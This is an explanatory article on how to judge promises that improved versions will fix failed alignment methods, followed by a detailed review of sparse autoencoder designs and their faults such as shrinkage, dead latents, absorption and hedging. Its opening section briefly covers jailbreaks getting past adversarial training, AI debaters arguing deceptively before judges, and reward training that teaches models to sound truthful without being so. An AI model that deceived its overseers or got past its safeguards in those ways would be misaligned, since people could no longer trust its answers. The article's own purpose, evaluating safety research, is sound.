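# Promises That Scale or Improved Variants Will Fix Failed Alignment Methods

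## What does it mean to promise that a better version will fix a failed method?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. When researchers test an alignment method that others have proposed, they often report a negative finding, meaning that the method does not do what its proponents claimed or does no better than a simpler tool. Proponents often answer that the version that failed was early or weak, and that a later version will succeed.

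An answer of that kind is a promissory note, and critics in other fields have made the same comparison to finance. In *The New Promissory Materialism*, a section of a 1977 book, the philosopher Karl Popper objected to thinkers who granted that materialism (roughly, the view that there is nothing to the mind beyond the physical) was indefensible for now but promised that brain research would vindicate it. Popper compared this to a cheque drawn against future prospects. In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021), the neuroscientist Gomez-Marin made a similar complaint about plans to map every connection in a mouse's brain. In Gomez-Marin's view, a complete map of a worm's nervous system had explained virtually nothing about the worm's behaviour, and the enthusiasts had moved on to a bigger animal.

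### Some machine learning vocabulary

A language model is a neural network (a function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text. Chat systems are language models trained further to follow instructions. While a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers and passes it on. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls these numbers activations. They change with every input, while the adjustable numbers stay fixed once training ends. Researchers study activations in the hope of extracting information about the text, for example that it is in French.

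The simplest way to do this is a linear probe. Someone collects activations for texts whose correct label they already know, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a weight for each activation, plus a constant b. A new text with activations x₁, x₂, … gets the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and the probe labels it harmful if the score is above zero. This takes very little compute and can work very well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that such probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training data.

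A baseline is the simplest existing tool that a method must beat to be worth using. The linear probe is the usual baseline for more elaborate methods that read activations. Researchers also use baselines to mark the ends of a scale. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) compared the methods they tested with a probe with random weights at the low end and a probe trained on the correct answers at the high end.

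In reinforcement learning, developers score what a model does and adjust the model so that it earns a higher score, called the reward. For chat models, the reward usually starts with human raters, who score or rank the model's answers. Developers then train a second model to imitate those ratings and use its scores as the reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

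### Four methods and three kinds of promise

Four methods have drawn both negative findings and promises of something better.

- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a language model's activations from a few active units, called latents, in the hope that each latent stands for one concept; several teams have found that it loses to simpler tools.
- Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, looks for a "truth" direction in activations without any correct answers to learn from, by requiring a statement and its negation to get probabilities that sum to one; it often picks up some other prominent property of the text instead.
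- Debate sets two AI systems arguing for opposite answers before a weaker judge, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie; early AI debaters did not help their judges.
- Defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) include adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacks found against it; attackers keep getting through all the same.

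The promises take three forms. The first is that more scale will help. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that attackers had the advantage at every model size they studied, but suggested that larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. The second is that a more capable component will help. When judges did no better with two GPT-4 debaters than with a single GPT-4 adviser, Michael and colleagues wrote that the models may not yet have been good enough at deceiving and arguing. The third is that a new design will help. After their autoencoders did worse than linear probes, Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, which change the training objective slightly and seem to have reduced one known fault.

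### Why the reply can be reasonable

A negative finding concerns one version of a method, such as one autoencoder trained on one model's activations and tested on one task. The method rests on the much broader claim that some version of it will work. One bad version does not refute that claim, and early versions are often bad.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases from language processing in which researchers overlooked that newer models had reduced or fixed earlier failures. In 2017, Jia and Liang published an algorithm that altered the examples in a reading test called SQuAD to fool software but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. Two years later, a newer model scored 69 on the altered test, roughly halving the error, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current systems.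 In Bowman's other example, BERT, a language model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on a test of commonsense reasoning, while DeBERTa, a later model with a nearly identical architecture, got 96% right.

Part of the trouble is that negative findings go out of date without anyone noticing. Bowman observes that researchers tend to re-run successes on each new generation of models, but not failures. The paper proposes that reports of a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it. But the paper sees no reason to believe that larger scale will bring a satisfactory solution to social bias in language models. The error on the reading test had already fallen with newer models, while improvement on bias was only a hope.

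A promise that a better version will work is more credible when there is evidence for it. Michael and colleagues had some evidence for theirs, because skilled human debaters helped judges in the same study. But researchers often cannot tell whether a fault can be fixed with more work, even when they know the method well. Writing about autoencoders, Smith and colleagues said it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

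The promise of a better version can be a good reason to keep funding research on a method, but it is not a reason to deploy the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple baselines at probing. In the accompanying blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team allowed that some future form of autoencoder might be useful where the present ones are not, and thought it reasonable for people with a promising idea to pursue it. They asked readers not to confuse this with the belief that present autoencoders are great. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might one day use debate training to argue that a system is safe. It also says that this argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better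 techniques before they can rely on it.

### Why the reply can be empty

No number of failed versions can refute the claim that some version will work, because another can always be tried. This reasoning protects a hopeless method as well as a young one. As Gomez-Marin writes, "That time will tell is not an argument." Popper argued similarly that the physicalist's defense of materialism amounts to saying that no evidence is ever final, which is true on every subject and could equally be used to question the existence of cats.

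A financial promissory note avoids this problem because its terms are definite. Under the British *Bills of Exchange Act 1882*, it must be a signed, unconditional promise to pay "a sum certain in money", either on demand or at a fixed or determinable time. Research promises usually have no equivalent of the sum or the date. Howe and colleagues qualified their suggestion about larger models with "might" and "long run". Michael and colleagues offered two explanations for the GPT-4 result, since they also thought it possible that they had not tuned the model's instructions enough, and the same two explanations could have been given if the next model had failed. Both groups honestly labelled their conjectures as conjectures. The harm comes when other people count such a conjecture in the method's favour, because a claim that something "might" happen cannot turn out false.

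Critics also make claims about methods that nobody has built yet. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that successors to contrast-consistent search would run into the same trouble as the original. Their prediction is better than a hunch because they gave a reason and a way to check it. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, can satisfy the method's objective perfectly, so the objective doesn't single out truth, whatever the size of the model. They also published sanity checks that a successor could pass. Proponents could reasonably hold their own predictions to that standard.

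### When a promise counts as kept

Four conditions supply the terms that promises about alignment methods usually lack.

For the promise to hold, the original failure has to shrink on a test fixed beforehand. Otherwise, whoever builds the new version can pick a test that makes it look good. Newer autoencoder designs show the risk. They rebuild activations more accurately than the old ones did, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that this brought no significant gain in probing, where the old ones had failed. A negative finding usually provides a suitable test. Smith and colleagues made a point of this when they planned their project, and they recommend follow-up work that takes a known fault, finds its cause, changes that cause and then checks that the fault has become smaller.

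Disputes about whether a test is fair should also happen before the result is known. A commenter under the probing post argued that even an ideal autoencoder, one that had found every concept in the model, might lose to ordinary probes on this test, so the result should not weigh much against using autoencoders to discover concepts that nobody was looking for. Someone replied, conceding the point for anyone who had only ever wanted discovery, but said they had hoped for more themselves. I think both are right, but about different promises, and nobody had written down which promise was being made.

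The method also has to beat the simplest baseline, and that baseline has to be a good one. When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes use every word of a text, the share of comparisons these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the rival probes still used only the last word fragment, and the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7% once the team added a rival that could also use the whole text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders even beat chance. On artificial data whose true features the team knew in advance, autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

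A better version must also fix the fault rather than move it somewhere else. In their review of earlier work, Howe and colleagues note that some studies found larger models harder to attack, while attacks that fill the prompt with examples often succeed more on larger models, which can take in longer prompts. A developer who measured only the older attacks would report progress, even though users would be no safer.

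Finally, other groups have to reach the same result, and their agreement is stronger evidence if the groups are independent. Smith's team and Kantamneni's reached similar conclusions about autoencoders, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two results are less independent than they look. Korznikov's team shares no members with either. Kantamneni and colleagues also wrote that they had really wanted autoencoders to win, which makes the negative finding more credible.

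Each promise then gets one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | All four conditions hold. |
| Partly kept | The original failure has shrunk on the fixed test, but the method misses at least one of the other conditions. |
| Not kept | Researchers built and tested the promised version, and the original failure is about as bad as before. |
| Still open | Nobody has built the promised version, or nobody has run the test that would settle the matter. |

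Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders had done badly at spotting harmful requests because they had seen too little chat data, so they trained them further on chat. That closed about half the gap to the linear probes, but the probes still did better, so the promise was partly kept. "Still open" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because a proponent can keep a promise in that category indefinitely by never running the test. An open promise must therefore get less credit as the years pass.

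## Which faults of sparse autoencoders did the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs remove?

Four papers proposed new sparse autoencoder designs between April and December 2024. Critics had complained that the standard design reconstructed activations poorly and left many latents inactive. Researchers measured these faults before and after each change, so readers can check fairly closely which ones went away.

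### How the standard design works

A layer of a language model seems to represent many more concepts than it has activations. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction (a fixed pattern across the layer's activations) and that directions can overlap because only a few concepts come up at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) established the usual way of recovering these directions. According to Anthropic's summary, the method decomposed a layer with 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions.

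The autoencoder works in three steps.

1. The encoder takes the layer's activations x, subtracts an offset b_dec, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights W_enc and adds a second offset b_enc. This gives one number per latent.
2. A function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the latents' values are f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc). A latent with a value above zero is active, or "fires".
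3. The decoder has one direction dᵢ for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds everything up: x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ, which keeps most latents at zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents for every word fragment (token), too many for anyone to interpret.

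Researchers want a low L0, which is the number of active latents. But L0 changes in jumps, and training works by small adjustments that need a smooth quantity, so researchers penalize the sum of the latents' values instead. One problem with this penalty is that training could lower it by halving every latent and doubling the length of its direction, without making the description any sparser. To prevent this, researchers have to fix the length of each direction at one.

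### What critics found wrong with it

The best-understood fault is shrinkage. If a latent should have the value x, training gives it the value a that minimises (x − a)² + λa. Setting the derivative, −2(x − a) + λ, to zero gives a = x − λ/2. With x = 2 and λ = 0.6, the latent comes out at 1.7, where the loss is 0.09 + 1.02 = 1.11, compared with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 at the correct value. Every active latent comes out 0.3 too low, so weak signals lose the largest share of their value, and a latent that should be 0.5 comes out at 0.2.

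Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, traced part of the poor reconstruction to this effect. They also cited an earlier team's measurement of how much poor reconstruction harms a model. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70m, a tiny research model, with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

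A second cause of bad reconstruction is that ReLU uses the same number to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. Suppose the encoder's value for some concept is around 0, with noise, when the concept is absent, and around 2 when it is present. If the latent fires on anything above 0, it fires on half the inputs that lack the concept. The encoder can raise the threshold to 1 only by subtracting 1 from every value, which also reduces the correct value of 2 to 1.

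Sparse autoencoders can also have dead latents, which stop firing during training and never start again. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and noted that an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones. The usual countermeasure was resampling, which means periodically giving dead latents fresh starting weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried an alternative called ghost grads, which adds a term to the loss to revive dead latents, but it did worse than resampling until the team modified it.

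### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two parts. The gate determines whether a latent fires, and the other part estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer lowers the estimated strength. The two parts share most of their weights, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

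A yes-or-no gate provides no useful gradient for training, so Gated autoencoders add a third term to the loss. This term trains the gate's values, before they are turned into a yes or no, to reconstruct the activations through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step takes about 50% more compute as a result, so the ReLU autoencoders were given 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair.

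The tests covered a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. The team measured shrinkage with a number γ, which is 1 for an unbiased autoencoder and lower when reconstructions are too small. Here is one closely matched pair of runs on Gemma-7B, after layer 20. The perplexities are converted from the losses in the team's tables.

| Measure | ReLU, 196,608 latents | Gated, 131,072 latents |
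| --- | --- | --- |
| Active latents per token | 27.8 | 29.3 |
| Shrinkage γ | 0.879 | 1.016 |
| Live latents | 88.4% | 98.7% |
| Perplexity with the reconstruction put back (12.7 without) | 20.7 | 16.1 |

At many of the places they tested, Gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents to do equally well. The design did not reliably solve dead latents, though. After layer 27 of the same model, about two-thirds of the Gated latents were dead. (The ReLU autoencoders there were far worse, with about 97% dead or more.)

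The team also tested how much of the improvement came from removing shrinkage. They froze a trained ReLU autoencoder's directions and learned only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gain. The L1 penalty had apparently also led training to worse directions, which rescaling and shifting the latents could not fix.

Raters who did not know which autoencoder a latent came from judged 342 latents and found the two kinds about equally easy to interpret. The slight advantage for Gated could have been chance (p = 0.06).

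### TopK autoencoders

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, dropped the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. No penalty shrinks the values, and k fixes L0 exactly, so there is no λ to tune.

The TopK team used its own test for shrinkage, holding the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed while an optimiser found the values that gave the best reconstruction. The values rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, which means they had been too low, but not in TopK autoencoders. As with the Gated design, correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the old autoencoders and the new ones. The Gated and TopK teams worked at different companies with different models, so their agreement is good evidence.

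TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, better than ReLU autoencoders at the same L0 and about as well as Gated ones. With 131,072 latents, TopK also damaged the model's predictions less than the other designs did.

The paper is best known for its dead-latent result: only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-4. But this came mostly from two training changes unrelated to keeping the top k. The first is to initialize each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Among latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, it selects the 512 or so that came closest to firing and trains them to reconstruct the live latents' reconstruction error. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation.

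In the same paper, ReLU autoencoders with resampling generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones. So the paper shows that a good training recipe prevents dead latents, but it gives no reason to credit the TopK function.

### JumpReLU autoencoders

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave each latent its own learned threshold θ. A number above θ passes through unchanged, and a number below it becomes zero. In the example above, a threshold of 1 would block most of the noise and leave a genuine 2 unchanged. The loss also penalises L0 directly instead of the L1 substitute: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0.

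The threshold θ is hard to train because, for a single input, a small change in θ doesn't change which latents fire unless an encoder output sits right at the threshold. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, because each small change in θ turns a few borderline latents on or off. The JumpReLU paper derives the slope of this average. Raising θ adds reconstruction error in the borderline cases but removes a penalty of λ for each latent it switches off, and both effects are larger when borderline cases are common. The paper estimates the slope from the encoder outputs that fall within a narrow window around θ. This technique is a straight-through estimator, meaning that it trains with an approximate slope in place of the true one.

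The JumpReLU team compared the three designs on Gemma 2 9B at three layers, with about 131,000 latents and 8 billion tokens of training. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently damaged the model's predictions less than Gated did, and was as good as TopK or slightly better. Five raters rated all three about equally interpretable. JumpReLU also had few dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss, whereas the original Gated recipe left around 40% dead at layer 20 despite resampling. The team called the design a "mild improvement", which seems right, though they had tested it thoroughly on only one model.

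### BatchTopK autoencoders

Gao and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of TopK: it forces every token to use exactly k latents, and they thought it would be better to fix only the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) built that version in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. In use, when there may be no batch, it instead applies a single fixed threshold estimated from training data.

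BatchTopK used one latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. It beat TopK on GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384. On GPT-2 small, it also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it again reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but it did less damage to predictions only in the sparsest setting, k = 16. The paper did not test whether people could interpret the latents, and assumed they would be about as interpretable as TopK's.

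Bussmann and colleagues also criticized JumpReLU because its L0 can't be set directly, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) repeated the criticism. *Jumping Ahead* had already addressed this in an appendix, with a different penalty that brought L0 close to a chosen target on Gemma 2 9B.

### What larger dictionaries improved

Gao and colleagues also tested whether larger autoencoders work better, and their main results were encouraging. With more latents, reconstruction error fell along a smooth curve, the model's predictions were damaged less, and latents became easier to explain and better at picking out known concepts.

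However, the curve seems to flatten. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders includes an error term that does not shrink as latents are added. With 32 active latents, this term is about a fifth of the error from guessing the average activations every time. It can't be a strict limit, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly. Gao and colleagues suspect that part of the activations has little structure to find. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, so the autoencoders have to grow as language models do.

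Damage to the model remained large. Putting the 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstruction back into GPT-4 made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on "loss recovered", the measure that the Gated paper used. The computing-power comparison is much more informative, because loss recovered compares the damage with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros. That replacement wrecks the model, so even a poor autoencoder gets a high score.

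The team reports at the end of the paper that many activations of the autoencoders' latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single concept. They believed that better techniques and greater scale could "potentially" overcome this, but did not say how much scale it would take or when it might happen.

### Current practice and new faults

Researchers have settled on two of these designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes as the state of the art. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, while *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *VFUSE* (2026), which applies the method to biology, use BatchTopK. A BatchTopK autoencoder with its fixed threshold is a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all share one θ. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why the newer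 designs work better: ReLU corresponds to penalising the sum of the latents' values, while TopK and JumpReLU correspond to penalising the number of active latents, which is what researchers originally wanted to do.

The new designs brought a new fault, latents that fire very often. In *Jumping Ahead*, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones did, and these latents tended to be hard to interpret. Fewer than 0.06% of latents fired this often, which is at most 78 out of 131,000. But 78 latents that each fired on a tenth of tokens would make up about eight of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token.

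Some of these latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active ones in GPT-2 small and found that the top two, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, tracked how far into the text the token was. Others came in opposed pairs that partly cancelled out, which the team attributed to a failure of training. *Jumping Ahead* suggests in a footnote that removing the frequently active latents might push JumpReLU's accuracy back towards Gated's, in which case these latents account for part of JumpReLU's improvement.

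These designs leave other faults in place. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are real concepts will merge concepts that tend to occur together. They attribute this to the reconstruction error in the loss, which all of these designs keep. *Sparse but Wrong* found that setting L0 incorrectly makes an autoencoder learn incorrect latents, so a poor choice of k can cause this fault. Feature absorption, described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is another problem and prompted the Matryoshka design.

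### Verdict on each fault

The new designs removed shrinkage, as promised. Two separate teams found it gone, using different tests on different models. The new designs also beat the simplest alternative, rescaling an old autoencoder's values.

The newer designs only partly removed **dead latents**. There are far fewer of them, but mainly because of training recipes, and ReLU autoencoders with resampling did as well at avoiding them in OpenAI's comparison. Researchers still need such remedies. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses BatchTopK and still resamples dead latents every ten passes through the data.

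The new designs partly fixed poor reconstruction. All of them rebuilt activations better than ReLU autoencoders at the same L0, and several teams reproduced this. But the frequently firing latents may be a side effect of this improvement, so the fix counts as only partial.

**The new designs reduced the damage to the model but did not remove it.** In the Gemma-7B runs above, the Gated design cut the added loss by about half. A reconstruction that lowers GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute is still far from a faithful account of what GPT-4 computes.

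Frequently firing latents remain an open problem. The JumpReLU team expected that a change to the loss could reduce them, but did not test one in its paper.

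## Did Matryoshka autoencoders stop general concepts from being absorbed into specific ones?

The designs that fixed shrinkage did not address feature absorption. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a latent for a more specific concept represents the general concept there instead. Matryoshka autoencoders, a 2025 design, change the training loss to prevent this.

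### Splitting and absorption

Larger autoencoders tend to split general concepts, replacing one latent from a smaller autoencoder with several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One of these autoencoders has separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues did not consider this much of a problem, since anyone who looks can find both latents and use them together.

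Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope autoencoder, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires there instead. Someone who looked only at the texts where latent 6510 fires would call it an S detector and not see that it misses "short". Such a gap matters little for spelling but would matter a lot in a latent that seemed to track deception.

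The team checked that latent 1085 does the S detector's job. They trained a linear probe to recognise tokens that start with S and compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latent 1085 scored 0.12 against the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's score. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other latent. After the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

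### Measuring absorption with first letters

First letters make a good test because the correct answer is always known. The team gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a prompt that listed a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the new word. No autoencoder identified first letters as well as the probes did.

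They then calculated an absorption rate for each autoencoder.

1. Find the latents that track a letter. Start with the best one and add another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best.)
2. Collect the words that the probe gets right but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the wrong ones. Count the word as absorbed if the top latent's effect exceeds the next one's by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
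4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words the probe gets right.

The team chose the thresholds by looking at examples and argues that a wide range of values would give similar results. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the general latent fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then copied the first letter to the position where it produces its answer.

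Absorption appeared in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders tested, including some trained for the study on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones. Adding latents therefore made absorption worse, although it had smoothly improved reconstruction in OpenAI's experiments.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two perpendicular unit vectors, s and w. On the token "short", the activations contain s + w. An autoencoder can represent this sum in two ways.

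- **Two latents**, one for each direction, each with the value 1. The sum of the values (L1) is 2 and the number of active latents (L0) is 2.
- **One merged latent** with the direction (s + w)/√2, which again has length one. Its value is √2, so L1 is about 1.41 and L0 is 1.

Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the merged latent has the lower loss. The general latent still fires on other S-words, so nothing changes there. The encoder can keep the general latent from firing on "short" by using the weights s − w, because (s − w)·(s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, while an input containing only s still gives 1. Chanin and colleagues proved that a partial merger lowers L1 too, and that L1 falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction.

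Fixing shrinkage doesn't remove the incentive to merge a general concept into a specific one. Gated autoencoders still have an L1 penalty on the gate. JumpReLU autoencoders have a penalty for each active latent, so using one merged latent instead of two lowers the penalty. TopK autoencoders have no penalty but allow only a fixed number of active latents, so merging frees a latent to reduce the error elsewhere.

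Toy experiments support this account. A standard autoencoder recovered all four artificial features when they occurred independently. When the data changed so that one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared between those two and the others were unaffected. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on a slightly larger toy problem also showed clear absorption, even without an L1 penalty. Since most concepts belong to some broader category, the conditions for absorption are probably very common in real text.

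### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the early ones to manage on their own. Their main autoencoders had 65,536 latents and five nested dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all of them. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors:

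L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖² + α·L_aux

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first dictionary alone, x̂₂ from the second, and so on. L_aux is OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents.

In the example above, the smallest dictionary could contain the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the general latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs s and misses only w, an error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the general one, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case. Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the error of every dictionary that contains the general latent without the specific one. A small dictionary also has to cover all kinds of text with few latents, which favours general concepts, while the later latents can specialise.

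### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The team trained Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK to choose the active latents, and compared them with six other designs. The results below are for an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
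| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders reduced absorption to about a tenth of its previous level, with a fairly small loss in reconstruction quality. When more latents were active, both designs damaged the model's predictions about equally. Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train.

To test how usable the latents were, Bussmann and colleagues also trained a classifier on the most relevant latent for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a text's language. Matryoshka autoencoders beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level, but were the best of all the designs at only some levels.

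Two further tests measured concept erasure, which means removing one concept without disturbing others. In the first, the team trained a classifier to recognise professions from biased data, for example data in which all the nurses were women, and then zeroed the latents that carried gender. If those latents carry only gender, the classifier should then recognise professions. In the second, the team zeroed the latents for one category and checked whether only that category's classifier got worse. Matryoshka autoencoders clearly beat all six alternative autoencoders on both tests. Neither test compared autoencoders with simpler tools such as linear probes.

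The paper's other experiments are smaller. One used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact alongside specific ones for "Lily" and "Sue". This example illustrates the fix well, but it was hand-picked. On models trained only to play chess or Othello, Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other autoencoders, and somewhat worse when many latents were active.

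The most encouraging result is that Matryoshka autoencoders improved or held steady on almost every measure as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the other designs often got worse. The team concluded that the faults of large autoencoders were not fundamental and that other problems might also have simple solutions. The claim about other problems is a new promise, supported by one success.

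Google has since combined a Matryoshka loss with JumpReLU in its Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, which cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026).

### Hedging, the fault that got worse

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues replied that the Matryoshka loss reduces absorption but worsens hedging, the merging of concepts that tend to occur together. The inner levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder are in effect very small autoencoders, which are the most prone to hedging.

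A dictionary with a single latent and the same two directions, s and w, shows how the reconstruction error causes this. Suppose s occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with w on 10%, as in one of the team's toy models. A latent that points along s leaves an average error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards w reduces the error to 0.07, so training tilts it, and the "starts with S" latent becomes partly a "short" latent. Adding an L1 penalty did not remove the effect. When two features rarely occurred together, the latent instead picked up a negative amount of the second one.

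To look for hedging in real models, the team trained an autoencoder, added 64 new latents and continued training. If the old latents had included parts of the new concepts, they should lose those parts, so the team measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero, even with 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent CSS style sheets. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

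The smallest Matryoshka dictionary in the Gemma experiments had 2,048 latents, well inside the range where hedging was severe. Its size alone doesn't show how much harm hedging does there, because the later latents can correct some of the errors.

Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. The team's "balance" variant gives each level's loss its own weight so that the two faults can cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave a nearly perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, the team used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed fraction of the next larger level's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave weights of roughly 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. With these weights, the balance variant beat both the ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder and the plain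 one on probing, splitting and one of the two erasure tests, and absorption stayed low.

Heavier weights on the inner levels did better on the other erasure test, removing gender from a profession classifier, and the team could not explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had tried lighter inner weights in a shorter training run and rejected them because absorption and this same erasure score got worse. So the best balance depends on what the autoencoder is for. Chanin and colleagues also showed that a single weight per level can't always balance every concept. They suggested learning a separate weight for each latent, but left that for future work.

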